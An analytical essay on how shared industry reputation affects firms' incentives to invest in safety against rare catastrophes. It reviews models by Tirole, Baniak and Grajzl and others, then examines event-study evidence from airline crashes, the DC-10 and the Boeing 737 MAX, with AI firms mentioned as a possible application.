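# Rare catastrophes, shared reputation and safety investment: evidence from other industries and its bearing on AI

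## What it means for an industry to share a reputation

Firms in an industry share a reputation to the extent that outsiders judge each firm by what they believe about the whole industry. A serious accident at one company can therefore lose money for others that had nothing to do with it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites research showing that American electric utilities as a group lost market value after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Nuclear operators then set up a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

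A shared reputation may weaken a firm's incentive to invest in safety even before any accident happens. Outsiders cannot see how well a firm maintains its equipment or trains its staff, but they know which industry it belongs to and they hear about accidents. If an accident reveals that one firm skimped on safety, people reasonably suspect that similar firms have done the same. So a firm that cuts a precaution keeps all the money it saves, while its rivals bear part of the damage if an accident follows. Rivals also share the benefit when a firm is careful, though that firm alone pays for its precautions. Each firm is therefore tempted to free-ride by spending less on its own precautions and relying on a good name that others pay to maintain. Overfishing has the same structure, which is why Barnett and King call an industry's reputation an intangible commons.

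### Why outsiders judge a firm by its industry

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole (1996) made what he called a first attempt at modelling group reputation. A working paper with the same title (Tirole 1993) gives the reasoning at length. In his account, a group has a reputation only when outsiders see individual members' conduct imperfectly and fill the gaps with what they know of the group. If outsiders could see nothing of what an individual member had done, no member would gain anything by behaving well, and nobody would protect the group's name. The group's name would also be irrelevant if outsiders could see everything, because they would judge each member on his own record.

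In Tirole's main model, a buyer decides whether to trust a supplier with an important job or only with a less sensitive one. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they gain from it. The buyer may not find out about past cheating, so a clean record is weak evidence and the buyer also considers how suppliers in general behave. Two outcomes can then persist under the same conditions. If most suppliers are honest, buyers trust anyone not known to have cheated, which gives opportunists a reason to keep a clean record. But a clean record earns little trust when cheating is common, so opportunists cheat too, which justifies the buyers' suspicion.

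Tirole then models a single period in which the temptation to cheat is higher. If members leave the group slowly enough, its reputation never recovers. Those who cheated have less reason to be honest afterward. Buyers cannot tell newcomers from older members, so they distrust both, and newcomers gain nothing from honesty. A one-period crackdown on cheating, by contrast, has no lasting effect in the model, though Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example, not a general result.

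Tirole's groups included the workers inside a firm. King, Lenox and Barnett applied similar logic to the firms in an industry in their chapter *Strategic responses to the reputation commons problem* (2002). According to Barnett and King's summary of that chapter, a reputation commons arises when observers cannot judge a firm independently of its rivals, so one firm's actions influence how they judge another firm or the industry as a whole.

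But Tirole's model fits workers in a company better than firms in an industry. In the model, a company can dismiss a worker it catches producing poor quality, and the fear of dismissal keeps the others diligent. Firms seldom have that power over a competitor. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that antitrust law stops companies from jointly boycotting a rival, and that a firm facing penalties under a voluntary safety programme can leave it.

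In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram give several reasons why outsiders do not make the effort to tell firms apart. Firms in one industry use similar technology and management practices, so the conduct of one is some evidence about the rest. Outsiders often lack the expertise to distinguish between firms, or would find it too much effort to acquire. People also judge a group too much by its most extreme members, because extreme cases come to mind easily.

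Publishing detailed safety data only partly helps a careful company separate its reputation from its industry's. Lenox distinguishes between the ability to assess one firm and the ability to compare it with its competitors. The data help readers assess the company, but readers can't compare it with rivals that publish nothing. The company may even attract more scrutiny than its rivals, because it has given critics more to examine.

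The point about extreme cases fits poorly with Tirole's definition, in which a group's reputation reflects the *average* past behaviour of its members. For rare catastrophes, the worst member may matter far more than the average. In *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, Fauchart and Cowan (2014) argue from the experience of European chlorine producers that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning that the poorest contribution sets the level for everybody, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether the town behind it floods. If they are right, one careless operator can damage the whole industry's reputation however careful the others are.

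None of this proves that firms with a shared reputation spend less on safety. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019), in *The benefit of collective reputation*, find that sharing a brand encourages free-riding in the long run but can also reduce the short-run temptation to exploit a good reputation.

### How the damage reaches other firms

The most familiar way one firm's failure harms others in its industry is through customers. Barnett and King report that when news broke of contaminated spinach in the United States, sales of all salad products fell, including those from producers with no contamination.

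Regulators can burden a whole industry for two reasons, only the first of which has to do with reputation. The first is that they sometimes cannot tell the good firms from the bad. The US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to fund the Superfund clean-up. The second is that a single rule for everybody is easier to administer and leaves less room for corruption, so a regulator may choose one even when it knows which firm was at fault. Blameless companies bear the burden in either case, and a company that had convinced everyone it was excellent would escape only the first kind.

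Lenox observes that public hostility also makes good staff harder to hire and keep, and that neighbours' protests can delay permits and the siting of new plants. Protesters sometimes single out one firm, but not necessarily the worst one. Campaigners against poor working conditions targeted Nike and Starbucks, although Barnett and King say that these companies' suppliers treated workers no worse than their rivals' suppliers did. Any prominent company could have been the target, so they all shared the risk.

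Investors mark down a sector's shares because they expect customers, regulators and employees to turn against it. A fall in share prices therefore mostly reflects those expected losses, and adding it to them would count the same damage twice. But the fall can also do further harm by making it more expensive for the firms to raise money.

### Losing together or gaining from a rival's accident

A spillover is a loss or gain that one firm's accident causes for other firms in its industry. Rivals gain when customers switch to them from the firm that had the accident, and they lose when the accident makes people fear the whole industry. Switching and fear can occur together, and whether the spillover is a gain or a loss depends on which is stronger.

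Yue and Ingram give an example from American brewing. When one state passed a prohibition law, the number of breweries in neighbouring states grew, because they picked up the trade. But when many of a state's neighbours had passed such laws, the number of breweries in that state fell, because prohibition no longer looked like a local problem and threatened the legitimacy of brewing itself.

If customers could always switch to a safer competitor, a firm with a poor safety record would lose business to its rivals instead of harming them too, and much of the free-riding problem would disappear. But customers can do this only if they can tell which competitor is safer and have somewhere else to go.

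It also requires the victims to be customers. A plane crash kills passengers, and frightened travelers can refuse to buy tickets. People who live beside a chemical plant may never have bought anything from it, so they can't stop buying in response to an accident. In Lenox's textbook case, a factory that pollutes a river bears none of the damage to the fisheries downstream unless regulators, courts or protesters make it pay.

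Spending on safety can be "too little" by either of two benchmarks. The industry benchmark is the amount that would be best for all the firms jointly, and firms fall below it when they free-ride on a shared reputation. The social benchmark is the amount that would be best for society, which also counts harm to outsiders. A monopolist shares its reputation with no rivals, so it meets the industry benchmark automatically, but it could still fall far short of the social one. Where most of the potential victims are outsiders, ending free-riding within the industry would leave much of the safety problem in place.

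### What share prices can and cannot measure

Most of the evidence on spillovers comes from event studies, which use share prices to estimate what an event did to the value of a firm. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, states the assumption behind them: in a rational market, prices reflect the effects of an event immediately. The researcher first looks at a period before the event and measures how a company's shares usually move with the market. That relationship gives a prediction for the days around the event:

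predicted return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's typical return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share's return responds to market movements. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one, and the researcher attributes it to the event.

Suppose an industry consists of six companies, each worth $10 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 0.8. One has an accident on a day when the market falls by 1%. The model predicts that each company will fall by 0.8%. The five rivals each fall by 3.8%, an abnormal return of −3%, so they lose $300 million each and $1.5 billion together. The company that had the accident has an abnormal return of −10%, a loss of $1 billion. If investors have judged correctly, that company bears 40% of the total loss of $2.5 billion.

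Now suppose that customers leave the careless company for two of those rivals, which have abnormal returns of +4.5%, while the other three still lose 3%. The average across the five is zero. An average near zero can therefore mean either that nothing happened or that the effects of fear and switching cancelled out, and we need the results for individual firms to tell which.

Published studies have found losses among rivals. Barnett and King report that a recall by one drug company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1%. In the car industry, recalls by Ford or Chrysler cost General Motors more than they cost the company issuing the recall, even though General Motors was an obvious alternative for disappointed buyers. Barnett and King concede that this research has not isolated the mechanisms, so it is unclear whether investors feared lost customers, new rules or similar recalls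 at other companies.

The method also has statistical weaknesses, set out in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025). The prediction depends on an accurate model, and errors grow when markets are turbulent. If the true β in the example were 1.1 instead of 0.8, the prediction would be off by 0.3 percentage points when the market moved by 1% in a day, and by 1.8 points when it moved by 6%. The paper re-examines a well-known study of firms with political connections during the 2008 financial crisis, when the market sometimes moved by more than 6% in a day. The study's large effects disappeared when the firms were compared with a portfolio of other shares built to match the firms' earlier returns.

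Errors also accumulate over long periods. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu consider the standard method reliable for short windows around events with random timing, and they prefer averages over many affected firms to estimates for a single one. The timing of accidents is usually random. A catastrophe that happens once is harder to study because it affects every firm in the industry on the same days, along with any other news affecting the sector. The method is least reliable for measuring whether the damage lasted for years, which is what a firm deciding how much to spend on prevention would most want to know.

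Above all, an event study measures investors' expectations, not safety investment. Rivals' shares may fall because investors expect strict new safety rules, so a price drop can accompany an improvement in safety. Share prices also leave out harm to outsiders unless investors think the company will have to pay for it. To find out whether firms had spent too little on safety, researchers need other evidence, such as staffing, maintenance records, inspection results and accident rates.

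### The industries that offer a test

Aviation has had enough fatal crashes for researchers to average over many of them, and passengers can usually choose another airline, so researchers have a fair chance of detecting whether passengers switch after a crash. Airlines were also responsible for airport screening in the United States before September 2001, so the quality of that screening, unlike share prices, is direct evidence about their investment in safety.

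Nuclear power is nearly the opposite of the airline case. Catastrophes are very rare, households cannot easily refuse electricity from a particular reactor, and the operators built an unusually strong system for policing one another. The chemical industry's experience after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India shows what happens when most of the dead are the plant's neighbours rather than its customers. Offshore oil provides a clear example of the regulatory channel, because the US government responded to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout by halting deepwater drilling even by companies that had no part in it.

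The 2008 Chinese milk and 2015 German car scandals involved deliberate misconduct, so they are less informative about accident prevention, but they let researchers track what happened to firms that had done nothing wrong. Self-driving cars are the closest parallel to frontier AI because a handful of companies are deploying a new technology whose safety outsiders can barely assess. Two of them, Uber and Cruise, have already had accidents serious enough to test how the public and regulators treat the rest.

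## When a shared reputation lowers safety spending and when it raises it

A shared reputation tempts a firm to free-ride, but it also gives the firm a reason to be careful, because its own accident would damage the reputation it relies on. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) models when firms still pay for precautions.

### How the model works

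Suppose an industry has n identical firms. Each firm that takes no precautions causes an accident with probability P, and the accident does harm H to other people. A firm can remove the risk by spending C on precautions. After an accident, it expects to pay damages of L, which is less than H. For example, if an accident does $20 billion of harm, the law caps damages at $2 billion, and the victims have a 50% chance of winning in court, L is only $1 billion.

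Every accident also damages the reputation of every firm in the industry, including those that took precautions. Baniak and Grajzl assume that each accident does more damage than the last, because a public already alarmed by one accident reacts more strongly to the next.

Let m be the number of other firms that take no precautions, and let R(m) be the reputation loss that each firm expects when m firms are careless. A firm pays for precautions if

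C < P × L + [R(m + 1) − R(m)]

The firm saves P × L in expected damages. The bracketed expression is how much its carelessness would increase its own reputation loss. Each of the other n − 1 firms would suffer the same increase, but the firm has no reason to count their losses.

The model has three kinds of equilibrium, meaning outcomes in which no firm would gain by changing its decision alone. If precautions are cheap enough, all firms pay for them, and if they are expensive enough, none do. At prices in between, some firms pay and others don't, even though all the firms are identical. A firm has more to lose from an accident when many others are careless, because another firm is then more likely to have one too, which makes the damage worse. So once enough firms are careless, the rest find precautions worthwhile, and the careless firms free-ride on them.

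When catastrophes are rare, this mixed outcome is possible only within a narrow range of precaution costs. Suppose there are five firms, P is 1% a year and L is $1 billion. One accident costs each firm $2 billion in reputation, and a second in the same year costs each another $4 billion. A firm that takes precautions avoids an expected reputation loss of $20 million a year if the other four are careful and $20.8 million if they are all careless. It also avoids $10 million a year in expected damages. The industry therefore divides into careful and careless firms only if precautions cost each firm between $30 million and $30.8 million a year. The range is narrow because two accidents in one year are so unlikely. Over a decade in which each careless firm had a 10% chance of an accident, the reputation benefit of precautions would be 40% higher, rather than 4% higher, when the other four were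 careless, so a divided industry would be more plausible.

### Five firms and a $60 million precaution

The arithmetic is simpler if every accident costs each firm the same $2 billion, however many accidents there are. The mixed outcome then disappears altogether. Suppose precautions cost $60 million a year. A firm acting alone would save

1% × ($1 billion + $2 billion) = $30 million

so it declines, whatever the others do. But if all five paid, each would also escape the damage from the other four's accidents, and would save

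1% × $1 billion + 5 × 1% × $2 billion = $110 million

If all five firms paid, each would be $50 million a year better off than if nobody did. But each would gain even more if only the other four paid, so none of the five pays.

By the industry benchmark, the firms should take any precaution that costs each of them less than $110 million a year. The social benchmark is higher because one firm's precautions prevent $200 million a year in expected harm to other people (1% of $20 billion). A precaution costing each firm $150 million a year would be worthwhile for society, but the five firms would not take it even if they cooperated perfectly.

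### The choice of baseline

Whether sharing a reputation has weakened a firm's incentive depends on what would have happened otherwise. With the same damages and the same 1% risk, there are at least three alternatives to the shared loss:

| Who loses reputation after an accident | What a firm acting alone saves each year by taking precautions |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 million |
| All five firms, $2 billion each | $30 million |
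| Only the culprit, $2 billion | $30 million |
| Only the culprit, $10 billion | $110 million |

Sharing a reputation triples the saving compared with no reputation loss. A firm that shares a reputation would take a precaution costing $20 million that it would otherwise skip. Baniak and Grajzl conclude that a shared reputation can make up for weak liability. In this example, a loss of more than $5 billion per firm would make every firm pay the $60 million without cooperation.

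Sharing cuts the culprit's saving from $110 million to $30 million if the culprit would otherwise bear the whole $10 billion. The claim that shared reputations cause under-investment relies on this comparison, which assumes that the public would punish one firm as heavily as it now punishes all five together. If people could identify the culprit, they might instead cost it only $2 billion and the others nothing. The culprit would then save $30 million by preventing the accident, as it does now. In that case sharing doesn't reduce any firm's spending, but it makes each accident more costly to the industry, so the same spending falls further short of what would be best for the firms jointly.

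Customers switching to rivals after an accident can reverse the problem. Baniak and Grajzl leave out both this and interdependent security, where one firm's carelessness physically endangers another's operations. Suppose that after an accident the culprit loses $10 billion of business and its four rivals gain $1 billion each. The culprit would save $110 million a year by preventing the accident, while the industry would save only $70 million. Firms would therefore pay for a $90 million precaution against their joint interest, though it might well be in society's interest.

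A shared reputation can also lead firms to spend more on safety than is best for society. When frightened customers leave an industry, other industries gain part of what it loses, so Baniak and Grajzl count only a fraction of the lost reputation as a cost to society. Suppose the fraction is 5% and an accident does only $1.5 billion of harm. One firm's precautions are then worth $20 million a year to society, but they save the firm $30 million, so it would spend $25 million on them. Introducing liability can make such overspending worse. *Producer Liability and Competition Policy* (Baniak, Guse and Grajzl, 2014), which follows up with a model of a market with few sellers, finds that society can be better off with no liability at all, depending on how much the courts are likely to award. Such overspending is unlikely for catastrophes, because the harm is usually far larger than anything the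 firm expects to pay.

### What rarity changes

P multiplies every term in these calculations. If accidents were ten times rarer, a firm would save $3 million instead of $30 million by acting alone, and $11 million instead of $110 million if all five paid. Acting alone, it would still capture 27% of the joint saving, so in this model rarity alone does not make free-riding worse.

But rarity makes it much harder to tell which firms are safe. A firm with a 1% yearly risk of an accident has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one. For a firm with a 0.1% risk, the chance is 98%. Suppose a customer thinks a firm is equally likely to be either kind. After twenty clean years, she should be only 55% sure that it is the safer kind. It would take about 243 clean years to make her 90% sure. But an accident in the first year should make her 91% sure that it is the riskier kind.

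The customer can learn more by combining the firms' records if the firms are alike. If she knew that all five were of the same kind, twenty clean years at each would raise her estimate to 71%. It is therefore reasonable to judge a firm by its industry when accidents are rare. A careful firm can do little through its accident record to earn a separate reputation before an accident happens, even though people can often identify the culprit afterwards.

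Rarity also matters when there is a limit to what a firm can lose. A catastrophe can do far more damage than the firm that causes it is worth. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages, and liability deters such a firm too little. For example, a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of doing $100 billion both carry an expected harm of $100 million. A company worth $10 billion could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it could lose at most $10 billion in the larger one, so its own expected loss from the larger one would be only $10 million.

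Reputation cannot fill this gap, because a company already bankrupted by damages has no further reputation to lose. Baniak and Grajzl add the reputation loss to the damages, which exaggerates the incentive to be careful whenever the two together exceed what the firm is worth. The firm's rivals, which stay in business, still suffer their share of the lost reputation.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists other reasons why firms take too little care, including overconfidence and the expectation of a government rescue. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurers can correct some of these distortions and applies this argument to AI developers. Trout thinks insurance can be particularly effective against catastrophes that are not caused by a product failing its buyers, because market pressure does too little to prevent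 them.

Firms can under-invest because they underestimate the odds, even if none of them is free-riding. If all five firms in the example believed that P was 0.5% instead of 1%, they would expect to save $55 million each by acting together. They would reject the $60 million precaution even if they could bind one another to pay for it. Managers who have never seen a catastrophe may treat a small probability as zero and so see no benefit in preventing one.

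Managers who expect to leave soon also have a reason to put off precautions that pay for themselves slowly. Suppose new equipment costs $300 million and reduces expected losses by $30 million a year for twenty years. Ignoring interest, it saves $600 million over its life, but only $150 million of that comes before a manager who will leave in five years is gone. The manager will also probably leave before any accident happens, since a 1% yearly risk adds up to only about 5% over five years. Shareholders could reward managers for reducing long-term risk, but only if they could see how well the firm maintains its equipment.

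### Does quality fall as more firms share a name?

Much of the theory of shared reputation concerns the quality of ordinary products. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, model N identical food producers whose customers know only the group's average past quality. The price depends on the group's reputation, which moves gradually towards the average quality of what the producers currently sell. Let r be the rate at which producers discount future income and s the speed at which the reputation adjusts. In the long run, each producer improves its quality only up to the point where

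extra revenue from a better reputation = (1 + rN/s) × extra cost of better quality

Producers stop improving sooner when the factor in brackets is larger. If r is 5% a year and s is 0.5, the factor is 1.1 for one producer, 1.5 for five and 6 for fifty. Quality therefore falls as the group grows, because each producer gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own improvements.

Slow learning strengthens this effect. If s were 0.05, the factor would be 2 for one producer and 6 for five. People learn slowly about safety from rare accidents, so rarity may make free-riding worse after all by delaying the reward for care.

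The formula may understate the problem because it assumes that the other producers raise or lower their quality one for one with the group's reputation, so one producer's improvement leads the rest to improve too. If they kept their quality fixed, the factor for five producers with s = 0.5 would be 5.5 instead of 1.5.

Winfree and McCluskey apply their theory to apple growers in Washington State, where the industry worried that its Red Delicious apples tasted worse than they used to. The example is weak evidence for free-riding, because the grading system rewarded growers only for colour, shape and size, which would have led them to neglect taste even if each had sold under its own name.

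They propose two remedies. The first is an enforceable minimum standard, set at the quality that a single owner of the whole industry would choose, which would leave every producer better off. The second is for producers to threaten to lower their own quality for a time if the group's reputation slipped. That threat makes little sense for safety, because carrying it out would risk more accidents.

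The number of firms also matters in Baniak and Grajzl's model if an accident costs the industry a fixed total that the firms share equally. If that total is $10 billion, a firm acting alone would save $60 million a year in an industry of two firms and $20 million in an industry of ten. An industry with very few firms should therefore suffer less from free-riding.

### Theories in which sharing helps

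Sharing a name also pools information, which can make a good reputation more valuable. A small producer may sell too little for buyers to find out how good it is, so it gains nothing from investing in quality. *Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2015) shows that small producers may invest if they sell under a common brand, because buyers can then learn from all members' past results.

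Fishman and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether the brand can expel members that don't invest. If it can, a larger brand always gives its members a stronger incentive to invest. If it can't, growth strengthens the incentive only up to a point, after which one member's bad product has too little effect on the brand's record to discourage free-riding. They cite a study of Italian wine in which a brand's reputation rose with the number of bottles it sold but fell with the number of producers. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which more sellers invested when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when they knew only the record of the seller they were dealing with. In that experiment, average quality fell as the number of sellers grew.

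Companies in an industry can seldom expel a competitor, so the version without expulsion usually applies to accidents. Unlike the members of a wine association, they also rarely choose whom they share a reputation with.

Neeman and colleagues give a different reason for sharing a brand. It can stop a successful firm from becoming complacent. In their model, each of two firms may or may not be competent, and only a competent firm can improve its product by investing. Buyers see the last two results. In one version of the model, only a competent firm that invests can produce a good result. One good result then proves that a firm with its own brand is competent. Another adds nothing to its reputation in the short run, so the firm is tempted to stop investing. If the two firms share a brand, a good result proves only that at least one of them is competent, so another good result still raises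 the price buyers will pay. Sharing therefore gives firms a stronger incentive to invest if they care enough about the near future and buyers already think most firms are competent.

The conclusion reverses if a competent firm that invests never produces a bad result. A bad result then proves incompetence, and firms with separate brands have the stronger incentive to invest when buyers think that most firms are competent. Preventing catastrophes looks more like this case because good precautions nearly always work, people take an accident as a sign of carelessness, and before an accident they tend to assume that operators are competent. Neeman and colleagues did not model rare accidents, but their reasoning gives little cause to expect that a shared reputation will improve safety where the public already trusts operators.

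Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), in *Collective Quality*, reach a similar result by considering what kind of news reaches buyers. Wine critics mostly publicise good bottles. If some producers in a wine region free-ride, the region's reputation suffers, and the other producers have more to gain from a critic's praise. Total quality can then be higher than if every producer had its own reputation.

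When only bad news comes out, free-riding has no such benefit. Fleckinger and colleagues measure costs and reputations on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value of a good product and a bad one is worth nothing. A producer then supplies good quality only if

cost of good quality ≤ e × μ

where e is the probability that bad quality comes to light and μ is the group's reputation. Free-riding lowers μ and so weakens the incentive for everyone else. Separate reputations do not guarantee a better result, because a producer from whom buyers expect nothing has no good name to protect.

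If an accident is the only way to detect a careless firm, e is the probability of an accident. At 1%, even a perfect reputation would lead firms to spend no more than 1% of the value of a good product on precautions. A group could also penalize members it caught, but for the best result the penalty would have to be 1/e − 1 times that value, which is 99 times at a 1% probability and 999 times at 0.1%. Firms with limited assets may be unable to pay that much. Fleckinger and colleagues find that the group can solve this problem by paying bonuses for good quality, if there is even a small chance of identifying it. For safety, this is an argument for inspections that identify careful firms before an accident happens.

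### Four questions for each industry

Theory alone cannot settle whether a shared reputation has made a particular industry less safe. That takes evidence on four questions.

1. Did blameless rivals lose? If they gained customers and lost nothing else, free-riding on a shared reputation cannot explain the poor safety of the firm that had the accident.

2. Was protection too low beforehand, and by what benchmark? An accident does not prove that it was, since even a firm with a 0.1% yearly risk will sometimes have one. Failed inspections and postponed repairs are better evidence, though they may show only that firms fell short of the social benchmark.

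3. Does shared reputation explain the shortfall better than capped liability, harm to outsiders, misjudged odds or weak regulation? Free-riding should be worst where many firms share a reputation and none can discipline the others. Capped liability should matter most for firms with few assets. If firms had misjudged the odds, they should spend more as soon as an accident corrects their beliefs, even if nobody changes the rules. And if the real problem was that the victims were outsiders, a company with no rivals should have been just as careless.

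4. Did safety improve afterwards? A fall in accidents is hard to detect when they were already rare, so changes in firms' precautions may have to serve instead. It also matters who brought the improvement about. Firms that act together to protect their common name provide evidence that they had been free-riding on it, whereas firms that improve only under new laws may have been responding to the regulator alone.

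## Airline crashes: who loses passengers and share value

Researchers have used ticket sales and share prices to estimate how much a crash costs the airline involved and whether its rivals lose too.

### What a crash costs the airline

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand for US airlines after accidents with the demand expected without them. According to Savage's research review, *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, their data ran from 1960 to 1985, and an airline that had an accident temporarily lost the equivalent of 10–15% of one month's traffic. For an average-sized jet airline, 15% would be about $40 million in revenue. But the evidence for this loss is weak. Borenstein and Zimmerman found little or no effect before the US government deregulated the industry in 1978, and only a weak indication of one afterwards.

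The $40 million in lost ticket sales is also hard to reconcile with the fall in the airlines' share value, which averaged only about $4.5 million. An airline saves very little by flying with empty seats, so its profit should fall by nearly as much as its ticket sales. Either fewer passengers stayed away than the traffic figures suggest, or investors failed to foresee the loss.

Whichever figure is right, it is small compared with the harm. Even at $1 million per life, a crash that kills 100 people does $100 million of harm, more than twenty times the average loss to shareholders. Borenstein and Zimmerman point out that insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident, but an airline cannot insure against losing customers.

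Later studies found larger losses. Spruit's master's thesis, *From Airplane Crash to Stock Price Crash* (2016), found that airlines' shares fell by 2.17% on the day of a crash. It also reports the results of Walker and colleagues (2005), who studied 138 crashes involving US companies. Over the first eight trading days, the airline's shares lost 3.3% if fewer than 100 people died and 7.0% if more did.

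However, these losses are a poor measure of how much an airline was to blame. In the same study, shares fell by 10.7% after crimes and terrorist attacks, compared with 3.4% after crashes with other causes. If investors were mainly punishing carelessness, attacks would probably not cause losses three times as large. Investors may have feared that further attacks would keep people from flying.

Investors' moods may also distort the figures. Kaplanski and Levy (2010) estimate in *Sentiment and stock prices* that the whole stock market loses more than $60 billion after an aviation disaster, although the actual economic loss is at most $1 billion. Prices recover within two days. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein doubt that such price movements give airlines any direct reason to improve safety, because they attribute the reaction to the use of airline shares as short-term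 investments.

### How rivals can gain and lose at the same time

Savage reports that Wong and Yeh (2003) studied airline traffic in Taiwan from 1981 to 1999 and found that, after an accident, the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average. Demand for other airlines also fell temporarily, by 5%.

A 5% loss at each rival can add up to more passengers than the airline that crashed loses. If six airlines each carry 100,000 passengers a month, the airline that crashed would lose 22,000 passengers a month, and its five rivals would lose 25,000 between them. Some of the 22,000 would probably switch to those rivals, in which case more than 25,000 of the rivals' own customers would have stopped flying.

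Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate switching from fear. Passengers can switch only to an airline that flies where they want to go, so a rival should gain more if it shares many routes with the airline that crashed. Fear of flying should hurt a rival whatever its routes. They therefore estimated an equation of this form:

rival's abnormal return = a + b × route overlap

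Here a is the effect on a rival with no routes in common, which reflects fear, and b is the amount a rival gains as overlap rises from 0 to 1. If a is −1% and b is 2%, a rival with no overlap would lose 1%, one with half its routes in common would break even, and one with complete overlap would gain 1%.

Bosch and colleagues found evidence both that passengers switch to rival airlines after a crash and that they become afraid to fly. Their small study covers 1978 to 1996. Spruit lists 22 crashes, after which the shares of the airline that crashed fell by 2.7% over three trading days.

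The number of deaths seems to affect which is stronger. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters. Spruit gives these figures from their study of 113 crashes:

| Deaths in the crash | Rivals' abnormal return | Trading days covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | +1.25% to +1.56% | 11 to 26 |
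| 10 to 99 | −0.52% to −1.38% | 3 to 26 |
| More than 100 | −0.77% to −1.01% | 2 to 5 |

Rivals' gains after small crashes look too large to come only from passengers switching airlines. If six airlines were each worth $10 billion and one had a small crash, a 1.25% gain would be worth $625 million to the five rivals together. But the airline that crashed would lose only about $330 million, using Walker and colleagues' estimate for crashes with fewer than 100 deaths. Rivals can't take more business from an airline than it loses. Errors also accumulate in estimates that cover several weeks, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

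The losses after large disasters are more plausible. With the same six airlines, the one that crashed would lose about $700 million, roughly 65% of the industry's loss, and its five rivals would lose about $385 million combined. If it had twenty rivals, its share would be only 31%, because losses of less than 1% at each rival would add up to more than its own loss. These figures are rough because they combine two studies that measured returns over different periods.

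Free-riding is a problem only when rival airlines lose more passengers to fear of flying than they gain from people switching away from the airline that crashed. Otherwise, rivals gain from the crash. If Ho and colleagues are right, free-riding is therefore a greater danger for the worst disasters than for minor crashes.

In January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Travellers had little reason to think another airline would have been safer in the same airspace, so fear of flying should have affected bookings more than switching between airlines did. American told investors in March that its revenue had been weaker than expected because of the accident and soft demand for domestic leisure travel. Delta's chief executive also said bookings had stalled after the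 collision.

But we cannot tell from these statements how much business airlines lost because of the collision. A Delta regional jet had also crashed on landing in Toronto in February, and consumers were losing confidence in the economy at the same time. In its formal announcement, Delta attributed its lower forecast to economic uncertainty.

### When passengers or regulators blame the aircraft

An airline also shares a reputation with every other airline that flies the same type of aircraft. In 1979 an engine broke away from an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and everyone on board died. Investigators eventually blamed damage from the airline's maintenance procedure, but by then regulators had also grounded the DC-10 at other airlines, for 37 days according to The Air Current, a trade publication.

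*After the Crash* (Barnett and Lofaso, 1983) found no detectable resistance to flying on the DC-10 less than a year after the crash. It used market-share data to estimate how many people still avoided the plane, and corrected for other changes that could distort a comparison of traffic before and after the crash.

In 1989 another DC-10, operated by United Airlines, crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC-10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) examined reservations from travel agencies in five states. In the first few weeks after the crash, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight chose another aircraft. Within two months, DC-10 bookings had recovered to within 10% of the expected level.

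Savage notes that, in studies of demand after crashes, price cuts can hide how many passengers would otherwise have stayed away. That does not seem to have happened after Sioux City, because Barnett and colleagues found no sign that airlines charged less for DC-10 flights than for flights on other aircraft. The recovery therefore suggests that people's fear faded.

Investors may distinguish between crashes that implicate the manufacturer and crashes that do not. Spruit reports that Krieger and Chen (2015) found significant falls in a manufacturer's share price when people suspected a link between its aircraft and the accident, and smaller falls when they did not. But the evidence is mixed, since neither Chance and Ferris (1987), who looked at 35 crashes, nor Spruit found a significant average effect on manufacturers.

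The Boeing 737 MAX did far more damage to other companies than the DC-10 did. Two MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Regulators around the world then grounded the model. Airlines that had not had a MAX crash, such as Southwest, had to cancel flights because they could not use their MAX jets. These airlines' losses came mainly from the grounding rather than from passengers' fear, since there were no MAX flights left for passengers to avoid.

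An airline harmed by its supplier can often recover some of the loss, unlike one harmed by a rival's accident. It can negotiate compensation or a lower price for its next aircraft, and Boeing compensated its customers for the grounding. These payments shift part of the cost to the company that could have prevented the accidents, which reduces free-riding.

*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examined eight nonfatal incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell, while those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose. Investors evidently expected aircraft buyers to switch to those rivals and did not treat the incidents as a reason to distrust all manufacturers.

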